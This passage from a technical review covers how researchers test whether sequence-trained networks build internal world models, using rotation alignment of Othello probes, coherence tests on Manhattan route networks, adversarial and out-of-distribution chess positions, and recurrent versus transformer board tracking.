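among matrices that preserve all lengths and angles, which are rotations and reflections. *Geometric Stability* (2026) gives the solution. A singular value decomposition splits YᵀX into a rotation, a stretch and another rotation, written UΣVᵀ, and the best R is UVᵀ, which drops the stretch. As *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* (2026) notes, this direct solution requires knowing which vector in one set belongs with which in the other. For Othello that's easy, because both probes have a direction for "mine at C4".

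A rotation doesn't change the angles within a set, so a perfect match means that the two sets have the same internal geometry. An imperfect match can still score well by chance. If the second Iago direction were (−1, 0), the two Iago directions would be 90° apart, while the Classic ones are only 53° apart. The best rotation would still leave each vector about 18° from its partner, with an average similarity of 0.95. With few vectors and many dimensions, a high score after alignment means little unless it is compared with the score for unrelated vectors.

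More flexible transformations make this worse. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) generated pairs of artificial representations with a known correlation, aligned them in different ways, and measured the correlation on new data. When the true correlation was 0.30, Procrustes alignment gave 0.295, while an unrestricted linear map gave 0.399. But the Procrustes fit had 50,000 pairs in 64 dimensions, whereas the comparison of Othello probes has 192 pairs in 512 dimensions, and the researchers score the rotation on the same pairs they used to find it.

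### The scrambled vocabulary

*MetaOthello* trained an eight-layer network on 20 million Classic games mixed with 20 million Iago games. According to the notes published with the data, Iago uses the same 64 square tokens as Classic but assigns them to different squares, although the article calls the two vocabularies "disjoint". For example, the token for C4 in a Classic game might mean F7 in an Iago game.

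This is nearly the opposite of an anchor, which keeps its meaning in both languages. Because each token has one vector but two meanings, the network can't use the easy solution of giving matching moves the same vector. It first has to infer from the sequence which game it is processing. A few accidental anchors are still possible, since the extra token for a forfeited turn presumably means the same in both games, and a random reordering of 64 squares leaves at least one in place about 63% of the time.

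The mixed network scored 0.992 on Classic games and 0.991 on Iago games, slightly below the two single-game networks. The researchers trained linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" on each game separately and compared the 192 pairs of directions. The average similarity within a pair was about 0.03, no higher than for random directions. After Procrustes alignment in each layer, it rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for shuffled probes.

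The evidence is the gap between 0.68 and 0.98, and the size of that gap depends on how the shuffling was done. Probes of this kind tend to make a square's three directions point away from one another, whatever the network has learned. A stricter baseline would keep each square's three directions together and pair them with another square's, so that only the relations between squares could raise the score.

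A second experiment avoids the problem by using new data. The researchers ran matching Classic and Iago games through the network and fitted one rotation to the activations from all layers and positions. They then gave the network Classic games they had not used for the fit, rotated the activations at one layer, and ran the remaining layers. If the rotation converts a Classic state into the matching Iago state, the network should predict the right moves in Iago's tokens.

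With the rotation, the network predicted Iago moves almost as well as when it read Iago games directly, at every layer except the eighth. Without the rotation, its predictions scored about −2.9 as Iago moves, because it assigned high probability to Classic tokens.

At the first layers, the rotation may do little more than translate the tokens, so that the rest of the network processes an ordinary Iago game. Applying it at the middle layers is more informative, because the activations there already contain much of the board. In that case, the later layers computed the legal moves in Iago's vocabulary from a board built from Classic tokens.

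At layer 8, the rotation worked for the first prediction but got worse as the game went on. The researchers explain that only the unembedding comes after this layer, so a rotation there relabels the output but can't redo a computation already done in Classic's representation. This can't be the whole explanation, because if the last layer's Classic activations were an exact rotation of its Iago activations, rotating them would give the right output however they had been computed. So the rotation must fit less well at layer 8, at least when one rotation is fitted to all the layers at once. The researchers also suggest that the late layers are more specialised. Fitting a separate rotation to layer 8 would show whether the Classic and Iago activations there differ by more than a rotation.

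### The same vocabulary with different rules

*MetaOthello* also mixed Classic with two variants that use the same tokens but different rules. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two discs at the ends of a trapped row. In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear, the opening position is different, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.

| Classic compared with | Tokens | Rules | Similarity before rotation | After rotation |
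|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iago | Scrambled | Same | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| NoMidFlip | Same | Slightly different | about 0.95 | up to 0.05 higher |
| DelFlank | Same | Very different | about 0.67 | above 0.90 |

The figures in the last two rows hold for most layers, but not all. They suggest that the tokens largely determine the coordinates the network uses to represent the board. Much of the coordinate system stayed in place when the rules changed, but changing the tokens replaced it while preserving the angles.

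The same opening moves can be legal in both Classic and NoMidFlip but lead to different boards, and the network's directions for each square still reflected this. In the last layer, the probability that a square differed between the two games accounted for 95% of the variation in how different its directions were. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe could also identify which game was being played with about 90% accuracy. Adding the direction for NoMidFlip at layer 5 made the network favour that game's legal moves but barely changed the board that probes read from later layers. For this pair of games, the network therefore seems to apply part of the difference in rules without changing its representation of the board.

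### One board or two copies

The two Othello projects got similar results before rotation, although they appear to disagree about whether vocabularies align without anchors. In Hua and colleagues' network, a probe from one atomic language failed on the other, and in the *MetaOthello* network, the Classic and Iago directions were no more alike than chance. Hua and colleagues tested whether the two boards had the same coordinates, whereas the rotation test checks whether they have the same shape. The networks that Hua and colleagues called unaligned may therefore have contained two boards that differed only by a rotation, which their probes could not detect.

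Anchors probably help because an anchor has the same vector in both languages, and nothing else ties the two languages' coordinates together. What the network learns to do with that vector in one language, it also does in the other, so the simplest way to fit in the rest of each game is to use the same coordinates for both languages.

A rotation can't show whether the network has one mechanism or two. The probe directions for one game take up at most 192 of the 512 dimensions, so the network has room to represent two complete boards at right angles to each other. If two mechanisms had each learned the geometry of Othello, a rotation would map one board onto the other, and later layers would process the rotated board with the second mechanism. *MetaOthello* acknowledges this and concludes only that the two representations have the same structure.

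Experiments with English suggest that separate mechanisms are possible. Schäfer, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation*, trained networks on English text written in two disjoint vocabularies. A network that read all the text in one vocabulary reached a perplexity of 21.9 (lower is better), and one that read only half of it reached 25.3. A network that read half the text in each vocabulary reached 26.1, so adding the half in the second vocabulary made it perform slightly worse.

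The proportion of each vocabulary in the training text mattered a great deal. When 90% of the text was in one vocabulary, perplexity in the rarer one was 32.8, compared with 48.4 for a network trained on the same small amount of text alone. The average similarity between matching tokens' vectors rose from 0.02 to 0.28. Like a fixed probe, this measure doesn't account for rotations, but perplexity doesn't depend on coordinates. Schäfer and colleagues also compared the weight changes computed from matching texts during training. The similarity between these changes was 0.07 with an even split and 0.53 with the uneven one, which is more direct evidence of shared machinery.

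With ten equally common vocabularies, training on each one also helped the network with the others, perhaps because it lacked the capacity for ten separate mechanisms. Limited capacity might also explain the clusters that appeared when Hua and colleagues used 20 or more languages. The mixed *MetaOthello* networks were trained on only two games in equal parts, the arrangement in which the English networks shared least between vocabularies. Each game also had 20 million transcripts, enough for near-perfect play, so the scores could hardly show whether training on one vocabulary had helped with the other.

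Hua and colleagues tested whether further training in one language would improve a network's play in the other. They first trained networks on 460,000 games that all began with the same three moves, which left the networks weak at other openings. They then trained the networks further on 102,000 unrestricted games in only one language. The networks improved in that language but got worse in the other, even when eight anchors had made their representations of the board well aligned across the two languages.

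A shared representation of the board was therefore not enough for new learning to carry over. When the researchers trained networks to read two languages but answer in a third, further training in one atomic language improved play equally in both. In the first design, the extra training never rewarded the network for producing the second language's tokens, so part of the failure may come from difficulty naming moves rather than finding them.

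### Networks trained separately

Two networks that learn the same vocabulary from different random starts will also end up with different internal coordinates, so researchers have to align them before comparing them. Yuan and Søgaard used such an alignment to find that their seven Othello models had learned similar features. They trained models from both pretrained and random weights, so earlier training on text does not seem to determine what a network learns about the game.

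Their measure is harder to interpret than the rotation tests because they give no score for unrelated features. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) shows that wide networks and small samples raise similarity scores even when the features are unrelated. It corrects for this by shuffling how items in the two sets are paired, repeating the measurement many times, and counting only the similarity above the level found with shuffled pairs. For Othello, a second control would be a pair of networks with random weights, which might align simply because both would retain some information about the same moves.

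Alignment without labels has to find the pairing as well as the rotation, which *High-Dimensional Procrustes Matching via Tree Counts* treats as much harder than alignment with known pairs. Success would therefore be better evidence of common structure. But even a perfect match between two networks would not show that either one uses the matched features, or that a single network would share them between two vocabularies.

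Chen, Yuan and colleagues later trained one model on both move sequences and pictures of the board (*What if Othello-Playing Language Models Could See?*). It performed better and was more robust than models trained on moves alone. However, the two inputs differ in more than vocabulary, because only the pictures show the colour of every disc.

### Rows, columns and mistakes

Hua and colleagues' compositional language comes closest in these experiments to a real change of notation, because its tokens show that C4 and C5 share a column. A probe could transfer between this language and an atomic one with four anchors, but not without them. A rotation test on the networks without anchors would show whether the boards for the two languages nevertheless had the same geometry. The test could compare the boards only at the end of each move, because the atomic transcript has no position corresponding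 to the point between the column token "c" and the row token "4".

The results also come from a narrow set of conditions. *MetaOthello* trained each network only once, with one architecture and equal mixtures. Both projects used random Othello games. Their vocabularies all record the same facts about each move, unlike SAN and UCI in chess.

Comparing the network's rare mistakes across the two vocabularies could provide another test without a probe. Most positions can't show whether the network has one internal board or two, because a network that plays almost perfectly in both vocabularies will give equivalent answers either way. If one mechanism handles both vocabularies, an unusual position that leads to an illegal prediction in one should often lead to the matching illegal prediction in the other. Two separately learned mechanisms would be more likely to fail on different positions.

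## Whether behaviour is coherent across whole sequences

Probes and edits show what a network computes at one point in a game, and they require access to its activations. Other tests need only its outputs. In these tests, researchers follow the network's predictions over many moves and check whether it treats two histories alike when they lead to the same state, and differently when they lead to different states.

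### Why a legal next move proves little

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping discs into an upright grid with seven columns. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) simplifies the game so that play continues until the grid is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is then legal whenever its column has room, and the state is just the number of discs in each column.

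A program that has no information about the grid and gives each column a probability of 1/7 can look almost perfect on the usual measure. If the grid has n rows, each of the seven columns can hold from 0 to n discs, so there are (n + 1)⁷ states, and no column is full in n⁷ of them. With n = 1,000, that is 99.3% of the states, and the program can't make an illegal move in any of them.

Perfect accuracy would be much better evidence, because Vafa and colleagues prove that a network that gives positive probability to exactly the legal moves after every legal history generates exactly the legal sequences. But a network with near-perfect accuracy may still be far from tracking the state, because different states often allow the same next moves and differ only in what they allow later. For one pair of Connect Four grids, the shortest sequence that is legal on one and illegal on the other has four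 moves, and about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves do not distinguish them.

### Two histories, one state

In the 1950s, the mathematicians John Myhill and Anil Nerode found a way to define a state using only sequences. Two histories s₁ and s₂ are equivalent if, for every continuation x, the sequence s₁x is legal exactly when s₂x is. The Myhill–Nerode theorem states that a machine with finitely many states can recognise the legal sequences exactly when the histories fall into finitely many equivalence classes. It also states that the smallest such machine has one state per class, so two histories reach the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations. These states leave out details that never affect which later moves are legal, such as an en passant square that no pawn can use, which changes a FEN string but not the continuations.

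A test based on this idea uses two histories that lead to the same state, both written in the same notation. It resembles the test for encoding invariance, which uses one history written in two notations.

In a grid with two columns that each hold two discs, the histories 12 and 21 (column 1 then column 2, and the reverse) both put one disc in each column, so both allow the continuations 1, 2, 12 and 21. The histories 1 and 2 lead to different states, although either column is a legal next move after both. The continuation 22 separates these states, because column 2 has room for two more discs after history 1 but only one after history 2. The continuations 122 and 212 also separate them. Vafa and colleagues call the set of these three continuations the *boundary* between the two states. It contains every continuation that is legal from the first state and becomes illegal from the second only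 at its last move.

Now take a program that remembers only the last two moves, and rejects a column only if both discs went there.

| Continuation | Legal after 1 | Legal after 2 | Program accepts after 1 | Program accepts after 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 122 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 212 | yes | no | yes | yes |

*Distinction recall* is the share of the true boundary that the program accepts after one history and rejects after the other, which is 1/3 here. *Distinction precision* is the share of the program's own boundary that the rules confirm. The program's boundary contains only 22, and the rules agree that 22 separates the two histories, so its precision is 1. In general, let L(s) be the continuations that are legal after s and L̂(s) those that the network accepts, with B and B̂ as the two boundaries. Then

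recall = |B ∩ (L̂(s₁) \ L̂(s₂))| / |B|,

precision = |B̂ ∩ (L(s₁) \ L(s₂))| / |B̂|.

*Compression precision* uses two histories that reach the same state. The true boundary between them is empty, so any continuation that the program accepts after one history but not the other is an error. The program accepts 22 after 21 but rejects it after 12, so it scores 0 on this pair. The program that names columns at random accepts every continuation after every history, so it gets a perfect score for compression but 0 for distinction recall. A researcher therefore needs both measures.

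A language model gives every token some probability, so the researcher also has to choose a cut-off for counting a continuation as accepted. Vafa and colleagues require the model to give each token in the continuation a probability above ε = 0.01.

### Directions through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the measures to networks trained on directions through a Manhattan street graph with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence contains an origin and a destination, then compass directions such as "N" or "SW", then an end-of-ride token. The state is the current intersection and the destination.

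One training set contained the shortest paths for real taxi rides, a second contained the shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of origin and destination.

| Training data | Top prediction legal | Intersection read by probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
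|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks look excellent on the older measures, shown in the first two columns of numbers. The two networks trained on shortest paths, however, fail badly on the new measures, and the one trained on random walks fails the compression test for half the states.

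The compression test is strict. The researchers took two histories of equal length that reached the same state, sampled 30 complete continuations after one, and checked the probability the network gave each of those tokens after the other history. A single token below the cut-off failed the pair. If each continuation had 60 moves, a pair would need 1,800 checks, and a network with an independent one-in-2,600 chance of failing each check would fail half the pairs. When the researchers checked only the next move, the random-walk network scored 100%.

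The result also depends on the cut-off. In a separate run, they varied it for the random-walk network:

| Cut-off ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

No cut-off gives a perfect score on all three measures, and Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network is incoherent at every cut-off. But the network looks much more coherent at 0.0001 than at 0.01, and there is no principled reason to prefer either. At 0.01, a turn with a probability of 0.011 after one history and 0.009 after the other counts as an error, although the probabilities differ by only 0.002.

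The cut-off also penalises the shortest-path networks for fitting their data. Those data never include legal turns off the shortest path, so an accurate network should give such turns almost no probability, and distinction recall then counts many of them as missing. Low recall in these networks therefore partly reflects their training on shortest paths, and not only a failure to learn which turns are legal. A chess model may similarly give a legal move low probability because the move is terrible.

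The researchers reconstructed the map implied by the networks' routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. Their algorithm used real streets where possible and added a false one only when a route left the true map. The random-walk network's map contained streets whose direction labels contradicted their position, and others that would have to pass over the streets in between. As a control, the researchers added random errors to routes from the true map, at the same rate as the network's errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors in writing down directions.

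### Detours and Othello

An incoherent map might not matter to a driver who always gets a correct route, so Vafa and colleagues forced the networks off their routes. They replaced some of the networks' turns with random legal ones, always leaving a way to reach the destination. They also ran both tests on Li and colleagues' two Othello networks, one trained on random games and the other on championship games. The table gives the share of routes or games that stayed valid.

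| Network | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Othello, championship games | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Othello, random games | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The random-walk network handled detours until they replaced three-quarters of its turns, at which point its score fell to 0.74. The score fell to 0.51 when the researchers used the network's lowest-ranked legal turn as the detour.

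The Othello network trained on random games also scored well on the new measures: 0.98 for compression precision, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. This agrees with the editing experiments on the same network and shows that a trained transformer can pass these tests. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression precision. In both domains, the training data made a much larger difference on the new measures than on the older ones.

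Next-token training does little to make a transformer represent histories the same way when they lead to the same state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, point out that a transformer can attend to any earlier token, so it never has to summarise the past in a single vector. They add a second training task, predicting the network's next final-layer vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if a network does both tasks perfectly, its current vector contains everything in the history that helps to predict the future. The vector may also contain other information, so the proof doesn't guarantee that two histories that lead to the same state produce the same vector.

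Predicting several tokens ahead may have a similar effect. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that multi-token prediction improved compression precision on the shortest-path data and made routes more robust when detours replaced 1% of turns.

### Judging a written position by the moves it allows

Researchers often have to test the coherence of general language models through prompts, because they can't get the probability of every token. Vafa and colleagues used puzzles about three people in three seats, where each statement rules out some arrangements and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. OpenAI's GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two different lists of statements left the same arrangements possible, it gave conflicting answers about a further statement in 79% of cases.

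In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) ask a model to write down the current chess position. They then compare the legal continuations of the model's version, S̃, with those of the true position, S. Precision p_m is the probability that a sequence of m moves from S̃, each chosen at random from the legal moves at that point, is also legal from S. Recall r_m is the probability that a sequence chosen the same way from S is also legal from S̃.

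They argue that this is better than counting wrong characters or squares, because a position that is correct except for a missing king is nonsense in chess, even though more than 98% of the board is right and the string may differ by one character.

The researchers gave GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, the PGN of 10,000 human games, cut off after 5 to 50 moves, and asked for the position in FEN. With m = 4, average precision fell from about 0.6 for the shortest games to 0.015 for the longest. If each of the four moves had the same chance of staying legal, that chance would be 88% for the shortest games and 35% for the longest. The new measure agreed fairly well with the number of wrong characters overall (rank correlation 0.69), but the agreement weakened as games got longer.

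A low score is hard to interpret because the model has to write FEN as well as track the game. Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B did far better when it could draw the board instead. Harang and colleagues accept that a failed reconstruction doesn't prove that a model has lost track of the position. The measure can also exaggerate a small mistake. If a model gets every square right but writes "w" instead of "b" for the side to move, none of the legal moves in its reconstruction will be legal in the true position, so its precision will be 0.

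### Forcing an illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity, in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the cut-off by testing for soundness, which is a weaker standard than full recovery of the rules. A network is *sound* if the move it chooses is legal after every legal sequence that has a legal continuation. It doesn't have to give any probability to the other legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity chose this standard partly because a 1967 result by Mark Gold implies that no method can always learn the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone.

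One illegal move is enough to disprove soundness, so the researchers built an adversary to provoke one. The adversary plays White and always moves legally, while the network replies as Black with its most probable move. After history h, the adversary chooses the legal move a that maximises

f(a) = max M(b | h, a),

where the maximum is over all illegal replies b, and M is the probability that the network gives to a reply. In effect, it looks one move ahead for the position in which the network is most tempted to break the rules.

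Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks on chess moves in UCI notation, combining six sets of games with four training objectives. Three of the sets contained random games, and the other three games by people or engines. The objectives were next-token prediction and predicting equal probabilities for all legal options, each with and without a board probe trained at the same time. They started each attack from 1,000 openings of ten moves, taken from the network's own training games.

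None of the networks was sound. The network trained on 10 million random games with ordinary next-token prediction made legal moves 99.86% of the time in test games. The table shows how often it broke the rules when White chose moves in different ways.

| How White chose its moves | Games in which the network broke the rules |
|---|---|
| The network's most probable legal move | 17.2% |
| The network's least probable legal move | 51.6% |
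| The move that most confused the board probe | 54.1% |
| A random legal move | 67.3% |
| The move that most encouraged an illegal reply | 97.2% |

The second row uses the method from Vafa and colleagues' harder detour test. This method was a weaker attack than playing at random, so a network that survives it may still fail against a better-designed one.

Balogh and Jelasity's 97.2% failure rate includes games in which the network declares the game over too early (50.2% of games) as well as those in which it makes an illegal move (44.5%). For random play, the figures are 16.4% and 9.3%, which leaves much of the 67.3% failure rate unexplained. Malformed moves may make up the rest. The adversary caused illegal moves nearly five times as often as random play did.

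Many of the networks also became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the length of the longest games in their training data. The researchers take this as a sign that the networks don't represent the board independently of the length of the game. But the networks follow the GPT-2 design, which learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence. The vectors for places beyond the training length are untrained, so even a network with a good model of the board could fail there.

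The networks that seemed most robust had learned from 16 million human games. The adversary beat one of them, trained only on next-token prediction, in about 39% of games. When the researchers started games with 60 random legal moves instead of familiar openings, the figure rose to 86.4%. The network had seemed sound because the earlier games resembled its training games.

Of the kinds of illegal move that the researchers list, only moving from an empty square and moving an opponent's piece clearly imply that the network's internal board is wrong. The most frequent errors included trying to move a piece that had no legal move, and a mixed group with illegal castling and jumping over other pieces. A network that tracked every piece correctly could still make either kind of error by misapplying the rules.

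### Whether the chess networks used their boards

The adversary that tried to confuse the board probe tested whether a network chooses its moves from the board the probe decodes. It greatly increased the probe's errors but caused fewer failures than random moves did. When it led the network trained on 10 million random games to make an illegal move, that move was legal on the probe's board only 14.4% of the time. If the network had chosen its moves from that board, most of its illegal moves would have been legal there.

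Training the probe together with the network raised its accuracy from 95.5% to almost 100%, but the strongest attack remained just as successful, at 97.6%. The researchers also found that the change in the final activations that would improve the probe's output was almost at right angles to the change that would improve the network's prediction. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board state their probes decode has no causal role in most of the networks.

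The study of the 24 networks probed only the last layer. Hazineh and colleagues' Othello edits and Karvonen's chess edits both worked best in the middle layers, before the network had mostly computed its move. The results for the 24 networks are therefore good evidence that the board representation in the final activations doesn't cause the moves, but they don't show whether an earlier representation does.

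### A faithful map behind incoherent routes

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the layer 18 activations of the random-walk network that had produced the strange map of Manhattan. For each intersection, they averaged them over rides that passed through it and subtracted the average over all intersections. They then identified the current intersection in new rides by finding the closest average. For 99.6% of the intersections, this method was right at least 90% of the time.

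They also tried to change the taxi's location as represented inside the network. Each test used two intersections, X and T, each one turn from the destination but requiring different turns to reach it. After a ride to X, the researchers subtracted the vector for X from the activations at layer 11 and added the vector for T. In 93% of 200 tests, the network output the turn that leads from T to the destination. It never did so without the edit, and did so in 8% of tests with vectors for random intersections.

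They looked for streets in the activations by training a linear probe for each compass direction to predict which intersection a turn would lead to. The probes were right for 89.2% of legal turns at intersections they had not been trained on, compared with 0.03% for probes trained on shuffled answers. The activations therefore contain much of the transition rule as well as the state.

The network represents the direction of the destination separately from the streets. When the researchers removed the representation of direction, more than 99% of turns were still legal, but the share of long trips that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

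The illegal turns come from the way the network stores the map. It has vectors for more than 4,500 intersections in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so they can't all be at right angles. This overlapping storage is called *superposition*. On average, an intersection's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.67 with its closest neighbour. Suppose the signal for the true intersection has a strength of 430, which is typical of the histories in the compression tests. The same signal then gives the neighbour a reading of about 290, so background activity would have to add about 140 to make the wrong intersection stronger. If the signal falls to 170, the gap is only about 56, which is close to the usual level of background activity.

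The signal weakens most when a ride has lasted at least 60 moves and the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Only 0.1% of states in ordinary random walks meet both conditions. In the rides between distant intersections that Vafa and colleagues used to draw the map, 5.4% of states meet them, and those states account for 57.4% of the illegal turns. When Beckmann and colleagues removed the background activity and kept the true signal, the probability of an illegal turn fell by 63% to 90%, depending on the type of failure.

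Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar vectors, a pattern that counts against a network in Vafa and colleagues' later inductive bias probe. Here the similarity limits the effect of errors, because if the network briefly confuses two such intersections, its next turn will usually still be legal. It can then recover its place from its record of earlier positions. When the researchers erased that record on rides of about 30 moves, the share of positions they could decode fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

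### Where the compression test goes wrong

Vafa and colleagues interpreted a failed compression test as a failure to recognise that two histories lead to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues checked this in 146 pairs of histories and decoded the correct intersection for both histories in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The network's representation of its location was correct when the test began and became wrong later, during the continuations.

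They confirmed this by keeping 60 pairs of twelve-move histories fixed and changing only the destination.

| Distance to destination (moves) | Compression precision | Illegal turns per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 0.983 | 0.06 |
| 12–20 | 0.933 | 0.11 |
| 31–45 | 0.700 | 1.18 |
| 61–99 | 0.167 | 9.18 |

If the network had failed to treat the two histories as equivalent, a nearby destination should not have improved its score so completely. The score mostly measures how reliably the network follows streets that exist on the map over a long ride.

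A good score can also be misleading. Early in training, when only 1.8% of its rides stayed on real streets, a smaller network still reached a compression precision of 0.404 because it gave similar wrong continuations after both histories.

The explanation is incomplete, however. When Beckmann and colleagues added the correct intersection's vector after every move, compression precision rose from 0.524 to 0.691, which means nearly a third of the pairs still failed. Success in the hardest detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Either adding the vector at one layer only partly repairs the position signal, or something else also goes wrong on these rides.

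The defence doesn't extend to the networks trained on shortest paths, where the internal evidence agrees with the behavioural tests. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably decode only 12.7% of intersections in the first network and 17.1% in the second, which was trained on routes with traffic. A trained linear probe could still decode the position in the first network 92.3% of the time, but edits along the probe's directions produced the intended turn in only 20.5% of tests. Both networks had learned the direction of the destination much better than the map.

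The authors also compared two smaller networks trained on random walks, one with the extra training task that Teoh and colleagues proposed and one without it. The task raised compression precision only from 0.523 to 0.556 and detour success only from 77.5% to 78.5%, but it raised the accuracy of the probes for streets from 81.9% to 94.8%.

### What incoherent behaviour proves

Part of the disagreement is about what it means to recover a world model. Vafa and colleagues define it by which sequences a network accepts. By that definition, the random-walk network has not recovered Manhattan, whatever its activations show. But they also describe the reconstructed map as the network's implicit map, and the internal evidence contradicts this. A network with a largely correct map produced routes that seemed to require impossible streets because it sometimes tracked its position incorrectly.

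An incoherent pair of predictions therefore proves that the network's outputs do not always follow from the true state by the true rules, but it doesn't show which step failed. The network may have the wrong map, lose track of its position on the right one, apply the rules incorrectly, or give some legal moves higher probability than others. The same uncertainty applies to the chess networks. A researcher could separate the first two problems from the rest by correcting the network's representation of the board in the middle layers during an attack. If the illegal moves stopped, the network must have lost track of the pieces.

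The Manhattan network's representation of its position can be decoded, and the network uses it. The representation is not fully robust, because the network makes more illegal turns on long rides than on short ones, even though the street map is the same. Interference can cause failures even when the map is correct. Beckmann and colleagues suggest that more training on long rides to distant destinations might repair such failures without teaching the network any new streets. Until someone tries this, the evidence supports a map that works well on rides like those in the training data and becomes unreliable after about 60 moves if the destination is still far away.

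## Unfamiliar positions under the same rules

The Manhattan network did well on ordinary rides but badly on a kind of ride that was rare in its training data. Several chess experiments test for the same weakness. They keep the notation and the transition rule fixed and use *out-of-distribution* positions, which are unlike those in the training data but still obey the same rules. Memorised openings and common placements of pieces no longer help in these positions.

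A network that correctly computed every state and correctly applied the rules to it would be as accurate on strange positions as on familiar ones. If a network is less accurate on strange positions, some part of its computation must work only for typical games. But strange positions can also be harder for other reasons, such as longer games or more frequent checks, so the size of the drop means little unless the test controls for difficulty. Unlike adversarial sequences, which are built to exploit one network's weaknesses, these test positions are the same for every network, so the scores can be compared.

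### Tracking the board through random games

Walker and Lyons trained networks on 10 million human games from Lichess, encoding each move as one token. After every move, each network has to output the complete state as 75 labels, 64 for the squares and 11 for everything else, including the two counters. A state counts as correct only if all 75 labels are right.

The experiment tests whether the method a network learns for computing the board also works in games that no person would play. It can't show that a world model has emerged, because the training rewards correct boards directly.

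The three test sets contain 10,000 games each. The first contains human games from a later month. The second contains games in which a program chose every move at random from the legal ones. These random games last 328 moves on average, counting each player's moves separately, compared with 69 for the human games, so the third set cuts the random games to the lengths of the human ones.

The networks were a transformer and three recurrent designs called SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet, each in four sizes. The table gives the percentage of states each network got completely right, first in human games and then in random games of the same length.

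| Network | 1 layer, about 3M parameters | 2 layers, about 8M | 4 layers, about 18M | 6 layers, about 40M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 26.69 / 12.38 | 74.44 / 39.10 | 99.86 / 92.51 | 99.96 / 97.38 |
| SLiCE | 41.23 / 19.44 | 96.57 / 74.65 | 99.85 / 94.40 | 99.95 / 96.60 |
| Mamba-3 | 51.97 / 26.47 | 98.13 / 81.62 | 99.94 / 97.52 | 99.99 / 99.03 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.47 / 23.68 | 99.12 / 88.43 | 99.93 / 98.06 | 99.96 / 98.71 |

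The largest networks perform almost equally well on human games. On random games of the same length, the largest transformer's error rate rises from 0.04% to 2.62%, and the share of games it tracks without a mistake falls from 99.6% to 76.6%. For the largest Mamba-3 network, that share falls from 99.8% to 89.4%.

Unfamiliar tokens can't explain the gap, because the same 1,968 of the 20,480 possible move tokens occur in both the training games and the random ones. The networks hadn't simply memorised the human positions either. About 17% of the move sequences in the human test games also appear in the training data, but when Walker and Lyons left those out, the largest networks still got at least 99.93% of states right.

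Some dependence on the habits of human players remains. In human games, for example, the piece that moves from a8 to b8 is nearly always a rook. A network that had lost track of the piece could therefore guess a rook, but that guess would be less reliable in a random game, where a king or queen might well have reached a8.

The random games are much harder at their full length. The largest Mamba-3 network got 81.1% of states right and the largest Gated DeltaNet only 61.2%, although the two scored almost the same on the shortened games. Much of that difference comes from the counters. Gated DeltaNet got all 64 squares right 87.4% of the time, but both counters right only 65.9% of the time. After 500 moves, none of the four largest networks got any state completely right, though they still got 93% to 97% of the individual labels right. Few human games last that long, so the networks had probably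 seen almost no examples of such high move numbers.

### Why recurrence helps small networks

The recurrent networks had a large advantage over transformers at one and two layers. A UCI move leaves out the type of piece, so a network given "e5c6" has to infer what stood on e5. If the earlier moves include "g1f3" and "f3e5", the piece can be traced back in two steps to the knight that started on g1. A transformer has to trace this chain through attention, and with only one or two layers it can't follow many links in order. It can shorten the search by combining moves in parallel, but that also requires layers. It can also guess the piece from common patterns of play, but this fails in random games.

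A recurrent network updates a stored vector h at every move:

hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ),

where xₜ is the current move, and the matrix A and vector b depend on it. Even one layer applies as many updates in order as there are moves. If part of h represents the contents of f3 and another part those of e5, the right matrix for "f3e5" copies the first part into the second. The network then needs no chain of lookups. This is the practical counterpart of the limit on depth that Merrill and colleagues proved.

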